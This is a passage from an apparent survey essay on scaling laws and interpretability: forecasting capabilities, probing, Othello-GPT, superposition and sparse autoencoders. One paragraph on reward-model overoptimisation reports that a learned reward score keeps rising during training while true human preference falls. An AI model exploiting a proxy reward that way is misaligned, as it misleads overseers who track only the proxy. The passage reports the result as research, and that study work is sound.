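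This explains many jumps well, but it doesn't make the abilities predictable. Someone who wants to know when a model will add up a column of figures correctly needs the whole answer to be right, so the sudden rise is real for that person. To forecast the rise, a researcher would have to choose the measure beforehand and show that results from small models determine the rest of the curve, rather than draw a curve afterwards with a measure chosen for its smoothness.

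Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong option 0.25, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 0.35 and that same wrong option 0.40. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, which the usual scaling laws do not cover.

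In some older models, loss on a task fell with scale while accuracy did not improve. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two families of open models from 2022 and 2023 on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. As the models in one family grew 240-fold, to 30 billion parameters, their loss on the questions fell by 31%, but their accuracy stayed at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on simple arithmetic, however, rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín ran these tests in January 2024, and later models do far better at mathematics, so the results are not evidence of a limit on language models in general. But a developer who tracked only the loss of those models would have seen steady progress on the MMLU questions while accuracy stayed flat.

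Researchers usually predict a model's accuracy on a single task by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates accuracy to the model's average loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance improves with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on others, and that no single family of curves fits them all. They instead trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy, using 144 training runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network forecast accuracy over the remaining 80%.

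Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future loss. In 76.6% of comparisons between two models, it correctly predicted which would finish ahead. The logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones.

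The new forecaster's main advantage was receiving the probability the model had given to each of 256,000 words of text, not just the average. Hu and colleagues also built a version that received average probabilities and one that received only the earlier accuracies. The accuracy-only version did better than the version with averages on eight of the ten benchmarks they list, so including the average sometimes made forecasts for a particular task worse.

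The forecaster predicts scores for the rest of a training run that has already begun, which is a narrower achievement than forecasting GPT-4's loss from models trained with thousands of times less compute. It also provides no explanation for the scores it predicts. It is itself a neural network with 19.5 million learned parameters, and nobody understands in detail how it or the model being trained works.

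Even a perfect forecast of a model's test score would not establish what the model can do. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists reasons why a score can misrepresent a model's abilities. The questions may have leaked into the training data, the official answers may be wrong, and small changes of wording can alter the results considerably. Kearns also found that when researchers try to extract underlying abilities from a large table of scores, the result tends to reflect mainly the size of the model.

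### Scaling the later stages of training

All of these laws describe pretraining. Developers now also spend a lot of computing on training with rewards, where the curves look different, partly because a model can't solve more than 100% of a set of problems. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues in October 2025, drew on more than 400,000 hours of processor time. The researchers found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as computing increases, rising quickly at first and then approaching a ceiling. Some choices of method moved the ceiling, while many others mostly affected how fast the model approached it. By fitting a curve to the earlier part of a run, the researchers could predict the share of problems the model would solve after 100,000 hours.

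Developers can therefore forecast this stage too, provided they keep to one method and test on problems like those in training. They have to estimate the ceiling from each method's own results, because they have no formula for calculating it from the size of the model and the amount of data.

With more reward training, also, only the reward rises smoothly. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when the reward comes from a second network trained to imitate people's preferences. They used a larger network in place of the people so that they could also measure the true preference. As training went on, the imitation network's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. A developer who measured only the imitation network's score would have no warning of the fall. Both scores followed simple formulas, and the true score stayed higher when the imitation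 network was larger.

### Where the exponents come from

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. Theorists have since proposed several theories, most of which start from power laws in the data. In ordinary text, for example, a few words are very common and many are rare, and a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank. If a model learns common things first and rare things later, its loss will also fall as a power law.

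Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and calculated an exponent from measurements of the text. Their argument starts with how much preceding text is useful to a model. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens roughly as n^−β. A correlation estimated from P tokens of training text has an error of about 1/√P, so weaker correlations can't be distinguished from noise. The longest useful distance is therefore the one at which the correlation equals this error, which gives n* = P^(1/(2β)).

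Looking further back also makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that remains, above a minimum that never goes away, shrinks as n^−γ. Substituting n* for n gives the scaling law:

L − (minimum loss) ∝ P^(−γ/2β)

If β were 1, for example, a hundred times as much text would let a model use context from ten times as far back. Cagnetta and colleagues measured a γ of 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. With that γ, the tenfold increase in context would reduce the removable part of the loss to 47% of what it had been. Their predicted exponents closely matched the results of training two kinds of transformer on TinyStories and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, even though the formula has no parameters they could adjust to improve the fit.

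This theory is the most specific success so far, but it has limits. It covers training limited only by data, so it does not predict what happens as models grow. It also assumes that a network quickly learns whatever is learnable within the useful distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false of shallow networks. Finally, they could measure γ, a property of the text, only by training language models on that text, although different architectures gave consistent values.

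Barkeshli and colleagues showed that scaling laws can arise without power laws in the data. They made a random network of about 8,000 points and 53,000 links, and generated walks through it by following a randomly chosen link at each step. They then trained small transformers to predict the next point in a walk. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still fell as a power law with more parameters and with more data, and exponential curves fitted worse. Cagnetta and colleagues could still be right about what sets the exponent for English text.

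Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, disagree with Cagnetta and colleagues more directly. They argue that the exponents are the same for nearly all data because they come from general features of the networks. They attribute the fall of the removable loss with the cube root of training time to softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. They attribute its fall with width and depth to other mechanisms, including superposition, in which features share dimensions. The data would change only the coefficients, such as the 406.4 and 410.7 in the Chinchilla formula. They note that Chinchilla's data exponent is 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the corrected one, both close to a third.

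That is fairly weak support, since many theories could fit a number between 0.28 and 0.37. Barkeshli and colleagues also have results that seem to conflict with Liu and Gore's argument. When they replaced real text with progressively simpler imitations, the exponent for model size changed steadily, though the exponent for data stayed near a half. Liu and Gore could answer that their argument applies only when a few next tokens are much more likely than the rest, and their paper presents it as a proposal that needs more testing. A good test would be to train the same architecture on two sets of text for which Cagnetta and colleagues' formula gives clearly different exponents.

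Many things can produce a power law, so finding one does not identify its cause. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives one for a toy model that predicts each word from the previous word alone, through a bottleneck of limited width. Enoch and Dohmatob observe that similar curves can result from too little data, too small a representation, or training that stopped too soon. Barkeshli and colleagues object to the Chinchilla formula. They say it lacks theoretical support and often fits the measured losses worse than a small neural network does, although they grant that it is easier to interpret and useful for allocating compute.

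### The gas and its molecules

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature regardless of what its individual molecules are doing. They hoped someone would find the equivalent of statistical mechanics, the theory that derives such laws from the behaviour of molecules. Nobody has found a complete one for language models. The existing laws reveal little about the inside of a network, just as the gas law cannot be used to locate a molecule, because both relate only overall quantities.

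The experiments show that models can have similar scaling results even when they work differently. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages and computer code, the best model size grew as the amount of computing raised to the power 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for code. Yet a model that predicts code well presumably has to track things that matter much less in ordinary prose, such as which brackets are open. Kaplan and colleagues' models with 6 layers and with 48 had nearly the same loss, though they cannot have reached their answers by the same sequence of steps. The Chinchilla formula uses only N and D to describe a model, so it gives the same loss for two models that differ only in their random starting values, even if they learned different mechanisms, as the two exclusive-or networks did.

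Scaling laws let developers predict average performance, often before training begins, and help with the specification by showing how to divide a compute budget. They are much less reliable for single tasks, and they do not predict the answer to a particular prompt. They also give no information about what a network represents, which researchers have to learn by examining its activations.

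## When a network can be said to represent something

Machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a representation, but in that sense every network represents everything its activations correlate with. While a chatbot reads a recipe, for example, some of its activations will vary with the number of words so far, or with whether the writer is American, and many of these correlations may make no difference to its reply. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses a stricter definition from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the pattern can be wrong about the property.

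### Information, use and error

Information here means that knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. Writing Z for the property, h for the activations and H for uncertainty (entropy), the amount of information is:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

If half of all sentences have a plural subject, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a new sentence's subject is plural. If knowing the network's activations reduces that uncertainty to 0.2 bits, the activations carry 0.8 bits of information about it.

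Something can easily carry information that is never used. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printing factory as well as about the streets. A traveller who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets. Similarly, if we add a third hidden unit to the counting network for exclusive-or, and it copies x1 but has an output weight of 0, the unit carries perfect information about x1. It fails the condition of use because it has no effect on the output. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brains, where information confined to one area cannot explain what another area does.

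The possibility of error matters because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the activations can misrepresent a noun as a verb, which takes more than a correlation between activations and parts of speech, since a correlation can be weak but not mistaken.

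The counting network can make this kind of mistake. One of its hidden units, relu(x1 + x2 − 1), is active only when both inputs are on. Suppose x1 is on and x2 is off, but interference makes x2 arrive as 0.6. The unit's value is then 0.6 instead of 0, and the output is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, closer to 0 than to the right answer, 1. The unit has misrepresented one active input as two, which explains the bad output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a small network misrepresents two different inputs as the same and so gives the wrong label.

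Philosophers disagree about the exact list. Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, without claiming they are necessary and sufficient. Yetman gives four conditions that he considers sufficient together. The state must carry information, the system must be able to exploit it, exploiting it must make some behaviour robust, and the state must help cause that behaviour. His list doesn't mention error, and he doesn't require success. For example, a traveller who always holds the map upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map.

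### Training a probe

To find out whether activations carry information about a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. They run the model on thousands of inputs, record the activations at one layer, and label each record with the property's true value, such as a word's part of speech. They train the probe on some of these records without changing the model's parameters, then test it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the largest sum. An MLP probe adds a hidden layer, so it can detect more complicated patterns. The probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activations are known, so a low loss on new inputs puts a lower bound on how much information the activations carry about the property.

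A high score can mislead, however, because the probe may have done the work itself. If the activations merely preserve which word the model is reading, a large probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A language model has no reason to encode these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

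| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP learned the meaningless tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model holds information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

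The control task score depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the researchers switched to a randomly initialised model. If the score depended only on the probe's capacity to memorise, it would have stayed the same.

### Changing the activations

A probe cannot show that the network uses the information, so researchers intervene. They run the model up to some layer, change the activations there to remove or alter the information about the property, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with the original output. In Harding's formulation, a network uses information about a property if its performance gets worse when someone reduces that information and changes nothing else.

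It is difficult to remove a property from a network's activations and leave other properties intact. Researchers do not know how the later layers use the property, so they can't be sure that an edit removes it in the form those layers use. Harding suggests an edit that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property, where plausible might mean linear and no larger than necessary. The same activations also carry other properties. To fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", a model may need both the number of each noun (singular or plural) and the grammatical structure of the sentence. If an edit meant to remove number also damages the structure, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model used number. Replacing one value with another gives stronger evidence if the model then produces the particular output that fits the new value, since random damage would rarely have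 that effect.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with a transformer of about 25 million parameters. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and wrote each one as a list of squares, such as C5 and D6, without describing the board, the disc colours or the rules. They then trained the model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square in the list.

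In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained copy of the network. The error rate of MLP probes fell as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but never below 25.4% on the untrained one. So the MLP probes could not have been computing the board from the moves by themselves, or they would have been accurate on the untrained network too.

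To test for use, Li and colleagues kept the parameters fixed and changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They repeated the edit at several layers in a row, because a later layer would otherwise partly correct it. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The edited activations represented the wrong board, and the model predicted moves that were legal on that board but illegal in the game it had been given. The experiments therefore show error as well as use.

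Li and colleagues concluded that the representation had no simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found one by changing the labels. Their linear probes classified each square as empty, "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for probes trained to distinguish black from white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, so colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which no single weighted sum can compute. Ownership is also the more useful property, because the rules are the same for both players.

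With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the represented board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they used the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average fell to 0.02. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven other language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and found the board layout in all of them.

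So a network trained only to predict the next item in a list can acquire a representation of something that never appears in the list. But the researchers knew what to look for and could use a short program to calculate the true state of every square, an advantage they would not have with a model of ordinary text.

A common objection is that Othello-GPT may have many local rules instead of one model of the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. A programmer would write one general rule for flipping discs and apply it after every move, but a transformer with eight layers cannot apply such a rule 60 times in a row.

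Researchers who examined the network's internals in 2024 found much narrower rules. One neuron's rule is roughly that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours". The rule does not cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it gives the wrong answer when the disc on B4 or C4 is really "mine", so later layers have to correct it. Hundreds of other neurons each detect a small group of patterns that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network has a large collection of such rules, but they could not rule out that it also has a compact algorithm.

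Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of a game, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where its board was complete. It must therefore have worked out some moves without using the full board. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) instead tests how models extrapolate from a small amount of new information. Othello models tended to extrapolate according to which next moves were legal.

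The local rules mainly describe the network's mechanism. Many narrow rules can contribute to one representation of the board, and the edits show that later layers use that representation. The objection does count against the idea that the network calculates every move from a single complete board. The local rules may also explain why the model occasionally produces an illegal move, which a program with the general rule never would.

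### The linear representation hypothesis

The "mine" and "yours" directions are evidence for a more general claim. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state the linear representation hypothesis as follows. If the activations h encode the concepts C₁ to Cₙ, then each concept Cᵢ has its own vector cᵢ, and

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A vector is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can often detect a concept with a weighted sum of the activations and insert it by adding its vector to them, as Nanda and colleagues did.

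Order is a problem for the simplest version. If 2, 1 and 7 each have one vector, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum. A network could have a separate vector for "2 in first place", "2 in second place" and so on, which for 20 numbers and six places makes 120 vectors. But for every word in every grammatical role there would be far too many, and nothing would relate "2 in first place" to "2 in second place". Zhang and McCoy propose that networks build these vectors from two parts, one for the item (f) and one for its place (r):

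h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. They replaced the networks' activations with approximations built from this formula and a fitted linear transformation, and the output was still right 99.97% of the time. For large language models reading simple sentences, the approximation accounted for over 60% of the variation in the activations, leaving much of it unexplained.

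Some concepts need more than one direction. In several language models, the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. A single direction could only arrange them along a line, which would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are adjacent days. Seven unrelated directions would lose the order. The months form a similar circle. These cases contradict the strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a single direction. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which activations are a sum of parts and some parts are points in a plane.

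### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

Li and colleagues compared their probes with an untrained network, but many researchers have not made this comparison, and some popular methods do badly on it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations using a few items from a large learned dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on the open Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A language model then described what activated each of 100 items from every dictionary, and the researchers measured how well each description identified the tokens that activated its item.

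In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were about as good for the random networks as for the trained ones. They dropped to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This is probably because text already has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves much of it. If the word "Paris" always enters as the same vector, some pattern of activations will accompany it through any number of random layers, and "responds to Paris" will accurately describe that pattern.

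The dictionaries did differ in the range of tokens their items responded to. In the trained models, this range was wider in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, items responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, though they don't rule out that they do.

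*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for probes, for maps of which parts of an input mattered, and for methods that look for mechanisms. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number.

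The paper proposes a statistical test. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. They then make B copies with random parameters, apply exactly the same method to each, and count the copies that score at least as high. If there are k of them, the p-value is:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

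When the researchers probed BERT for whether film reviews were positive or negative, every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The test measures what training added, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information, because the words themselves reveal much of the answer and even a random network passes them on.

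What a comparison with a random copy tests also depends on which parts of the copy are randomised. The researchers probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places, then compared it with copies that had random layers but kept the learned embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. So the model had learned something about geography, but much of it was already in the embedding table.

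*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test "a low bar". A probe that passes has found something due to training, but the network may not use it. The paper also asks researchers to treat any explanation as an estimate, specify which questions about the network it should answer, and report how often its answers are wrong and how much the explanation changes with the data or the random starting values.

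### Several explanations for one network

More data and better statistics will not help if two explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a way to predict the answers to a set of questions about a network, and calls it identifiable if exactly one candidate explanation has the lowest average error on those questions. Identifiability depends on the questions and the candidates as well as on the network.

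The paper's example is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose a researcher looks for the part of the network that produces the output, and judges each candidate by deleting everything else. A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest explanation does not decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

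Removing one node at a time would be even more misleading. The output is still right after removing only A or only B, so a researcher might conclude that the network uses neither. Similarly, when researchers remove one component of a language model, others can compensate. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use a representation.

In this network, a different intervention gives the answer. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1. Someone who thought that only B mattered would have predicted 0. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that only A matters, so only the explanation with both nodes remains. Further tests can only rule explanations out, provided that at least one candidate is exactly right.

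The remedy depends on the source of the ambiguity. If many probes or descriptions fit the same recorded activations, allowing only simple ones helps. If a network has several routes to the same output, researchers need more varied interventions. Even those may not be enough, because two incompatible explanations can both pass many intervention tests, as happened with Méloux and colleagues' tiny exclusive-or network.

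Some people think a network implements one true algorithm, while others think an explanation only has to be useful for prediction and control. Both groups need to know whether the evidence favours one explanation over its rivals. In the two-node network, it was easy to see which intervention would distinguish the explanations. In a large model, a backup route may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

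## Neurons, directions and shapes as units of meaning

Researchers have no list of things to look for in a model of ordinary text, as they do with the 64 squares of Othello-GPT's board. To make one, they first have to decide what to count as a unit of meaning. The obvious candidate is the neuron. If each neuron responded to a single recognisable property, listing those properties would show what the model represents.

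### The cat and car neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a 2014 network that labels ImageNet photographs. They found many of its neurons surprisingly easy to understand. They could trace how curve detectors feed a circle detector, and how wheel and window detectors feed a car detector. But neuron 4e:55, in a deeper layer, responded strongly both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

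Polysemantic neurons make it hard to catalogue what each neuron represents. A researcher cannot tell from the activation of 4e:55 alone whether a picture contains a cat or a car, and switching the neuron off to study how the network recognises cars will also disturb its recognition of cats. Later layers may still distinguish the two, because they can combine this neuron with others that respond to only one of them.

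Olah and colleagues also described a car detector that seemed to pass its signal to several neurons in the next layer that otherwise responded to dogs. They thought the network was storing information about cars in the spare capacity of its dog neurons.

### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave a general explanation. A layer with two neurons can hold two features without interference by giving them perpendicular directions. If features are rarely active, though, the layer can hold more than two by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

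Suppose a layer has to store three features in two dimensions. It gives them three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores a set of active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. The same calculation on any two of these directions gives −0.5, so a single active feature also produces a false signal of −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU removes these false signals because they are negative.

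| Active features | Stored numbers | Readout | Readout after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly. When two are active, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely. How well this arrangement works depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.017, compared with 0.1 for a layer that stores two features perfectly and ignores the third. But if each feature is active half the time, the layer does better without superposition, because the error is 0.56 with superposition and 0.5 when one feature is ignored.

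Larger layers have much more room for this. In 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 directions can all be exactly perpendicular to one another, but two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 0.03. A layer can therefore hold many more than 1,000 directions with little interference.

In the three-feature example, both neurons are polysemantic. The first is positive for one feature and negative for the other two, and the second is positive for one and negative for another. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If a layer stores two features in the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), both neurons respond to both features, yet the features do not interfere because their directions are perpendicular. Rotating the axes would make each neuron respond to only one feature, which no rotation can do for three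 features in two dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, the natural thing to count is a direction rather than a neuron, and researchers need a way to find directions without knowing in advance what they mean. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and a team at Anthropic separately tried training a second network to do it. This network, a sparse autoencoder, has two parts:

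f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the model's activations, h, into a much longer list, f, in which most numbers should be 0. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. An item's number in f is how much of its direction the decoder adds. Training reduces two costs at once:

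|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many items or large amounts of any item. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

This compromise affects what the autoencoder finds. If the activations contain exactly one unit of a single direction, the autoencoder minimizes its loss by assigning that direction 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Combinations of features are a bigger problem. In the three-feature layer, the first two features together produce an arrow of length 1, halfway between their directions. An autoencoder with one item for each feature needs two items to rebuild that arrow, but a fourth item pointing halfway could rebuild it alone at half the penalty. If the two features often occur together and the dictionary has space, training will tend to add that item, even though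 the layer stores only three features.

Early results were nevertheless impressive. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 items, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language. A rater scored neurons and dictionary items from 0 to 14 on how well a description fitted them, without knowing which were which. The median dictionary item scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not suggest what the neuron responded to.

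In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use, with dictionaries of up to 34 million items for the residual stream midway through the model. One item responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers fixed this item at ten times its highest normal value, the model started to describe itself as the bridge. This effect on the model's behavior is much better evidence of what the item represents than a good description of what activates it.

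### What the autoencoders missed

Anthropic acknowledged that its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

A more general way to measure what is missing is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run. Researchers often reported the result as a share of the loss recovered. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 7.0 with the layer removed and 2.5 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered 90% of the difference. The remaining increase of 0.5 is enormous, given that Gopher and Chinchilla differed by 0.06 or less. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, therefore measured the damage in terms of training compute. He estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders usually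 made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI reported a roughly tenfold reduction for GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million items. Studying a whole computation means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could do more damage.

The dictionary also depends on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 items on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting values. Only about 30% of the items matched. If the items were simply the model's own features, different training runs should mostly find the same ones.

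Some descriptions of items fail in unexpected places. Suppose a dictionary has one item for words beginning with S and another for the word "snake". Training penalizes activating both items on "snake" more than activating one, so it may fold the S direction into the snake item and switch the S item off for that word. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found many cases of this, which they called feature absorption. A researcher monitoring the S item would think it worked until they found an exception.

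In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether autoencoders were useful in practice. They tried to detect harmful intent in messages to a chatbot, including kinds of message missing from the training examples. A linear probe on the ordinary activations was nearly perfect. Probes on autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds of message. Training the autoencoder on chats closed about half the gap. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority, though it still thought autoencoders could help researchers explore a model when they do not know what they are looking for. The probes relied on labelled examples, which are not available in a search for unknown features.

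These results, and the similar scores that Heap and colleagues got from random networks, led some researchers to reconsider neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) could account for a model's behaviour with about as few MLP neurons as autoencoder items. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) confirmed that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept respond to others, but found that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation. A neuron could therefore be easier to interpret than a list of everything that activates it suggests.

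### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread their own examples. In his view, networks do not pack concepts together arbitrarily, and researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

*推翻一切！* (Gao Yunyi 高允毅, 2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes the new account of neuron 4e:55, according to which it detects a V shape. A fox's pointed face, flames, the front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces produce a negative response. The original researchers had relied partly on images that an algorithm generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. ImageNet contains many photographs of cats and dogs, and the algorithm tended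 to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what the neuron responded to negatively.

The dog neurons that seemed to store cars turned out to detect left-right symmetrical objects that face the camera. Cars can face the camera too, so a car signal passes through these neurons on its way to the car detectors. Cammarata says that nothing in the network uses the combination as a hidden code for "car", and that he knows of no second published example of the kind.

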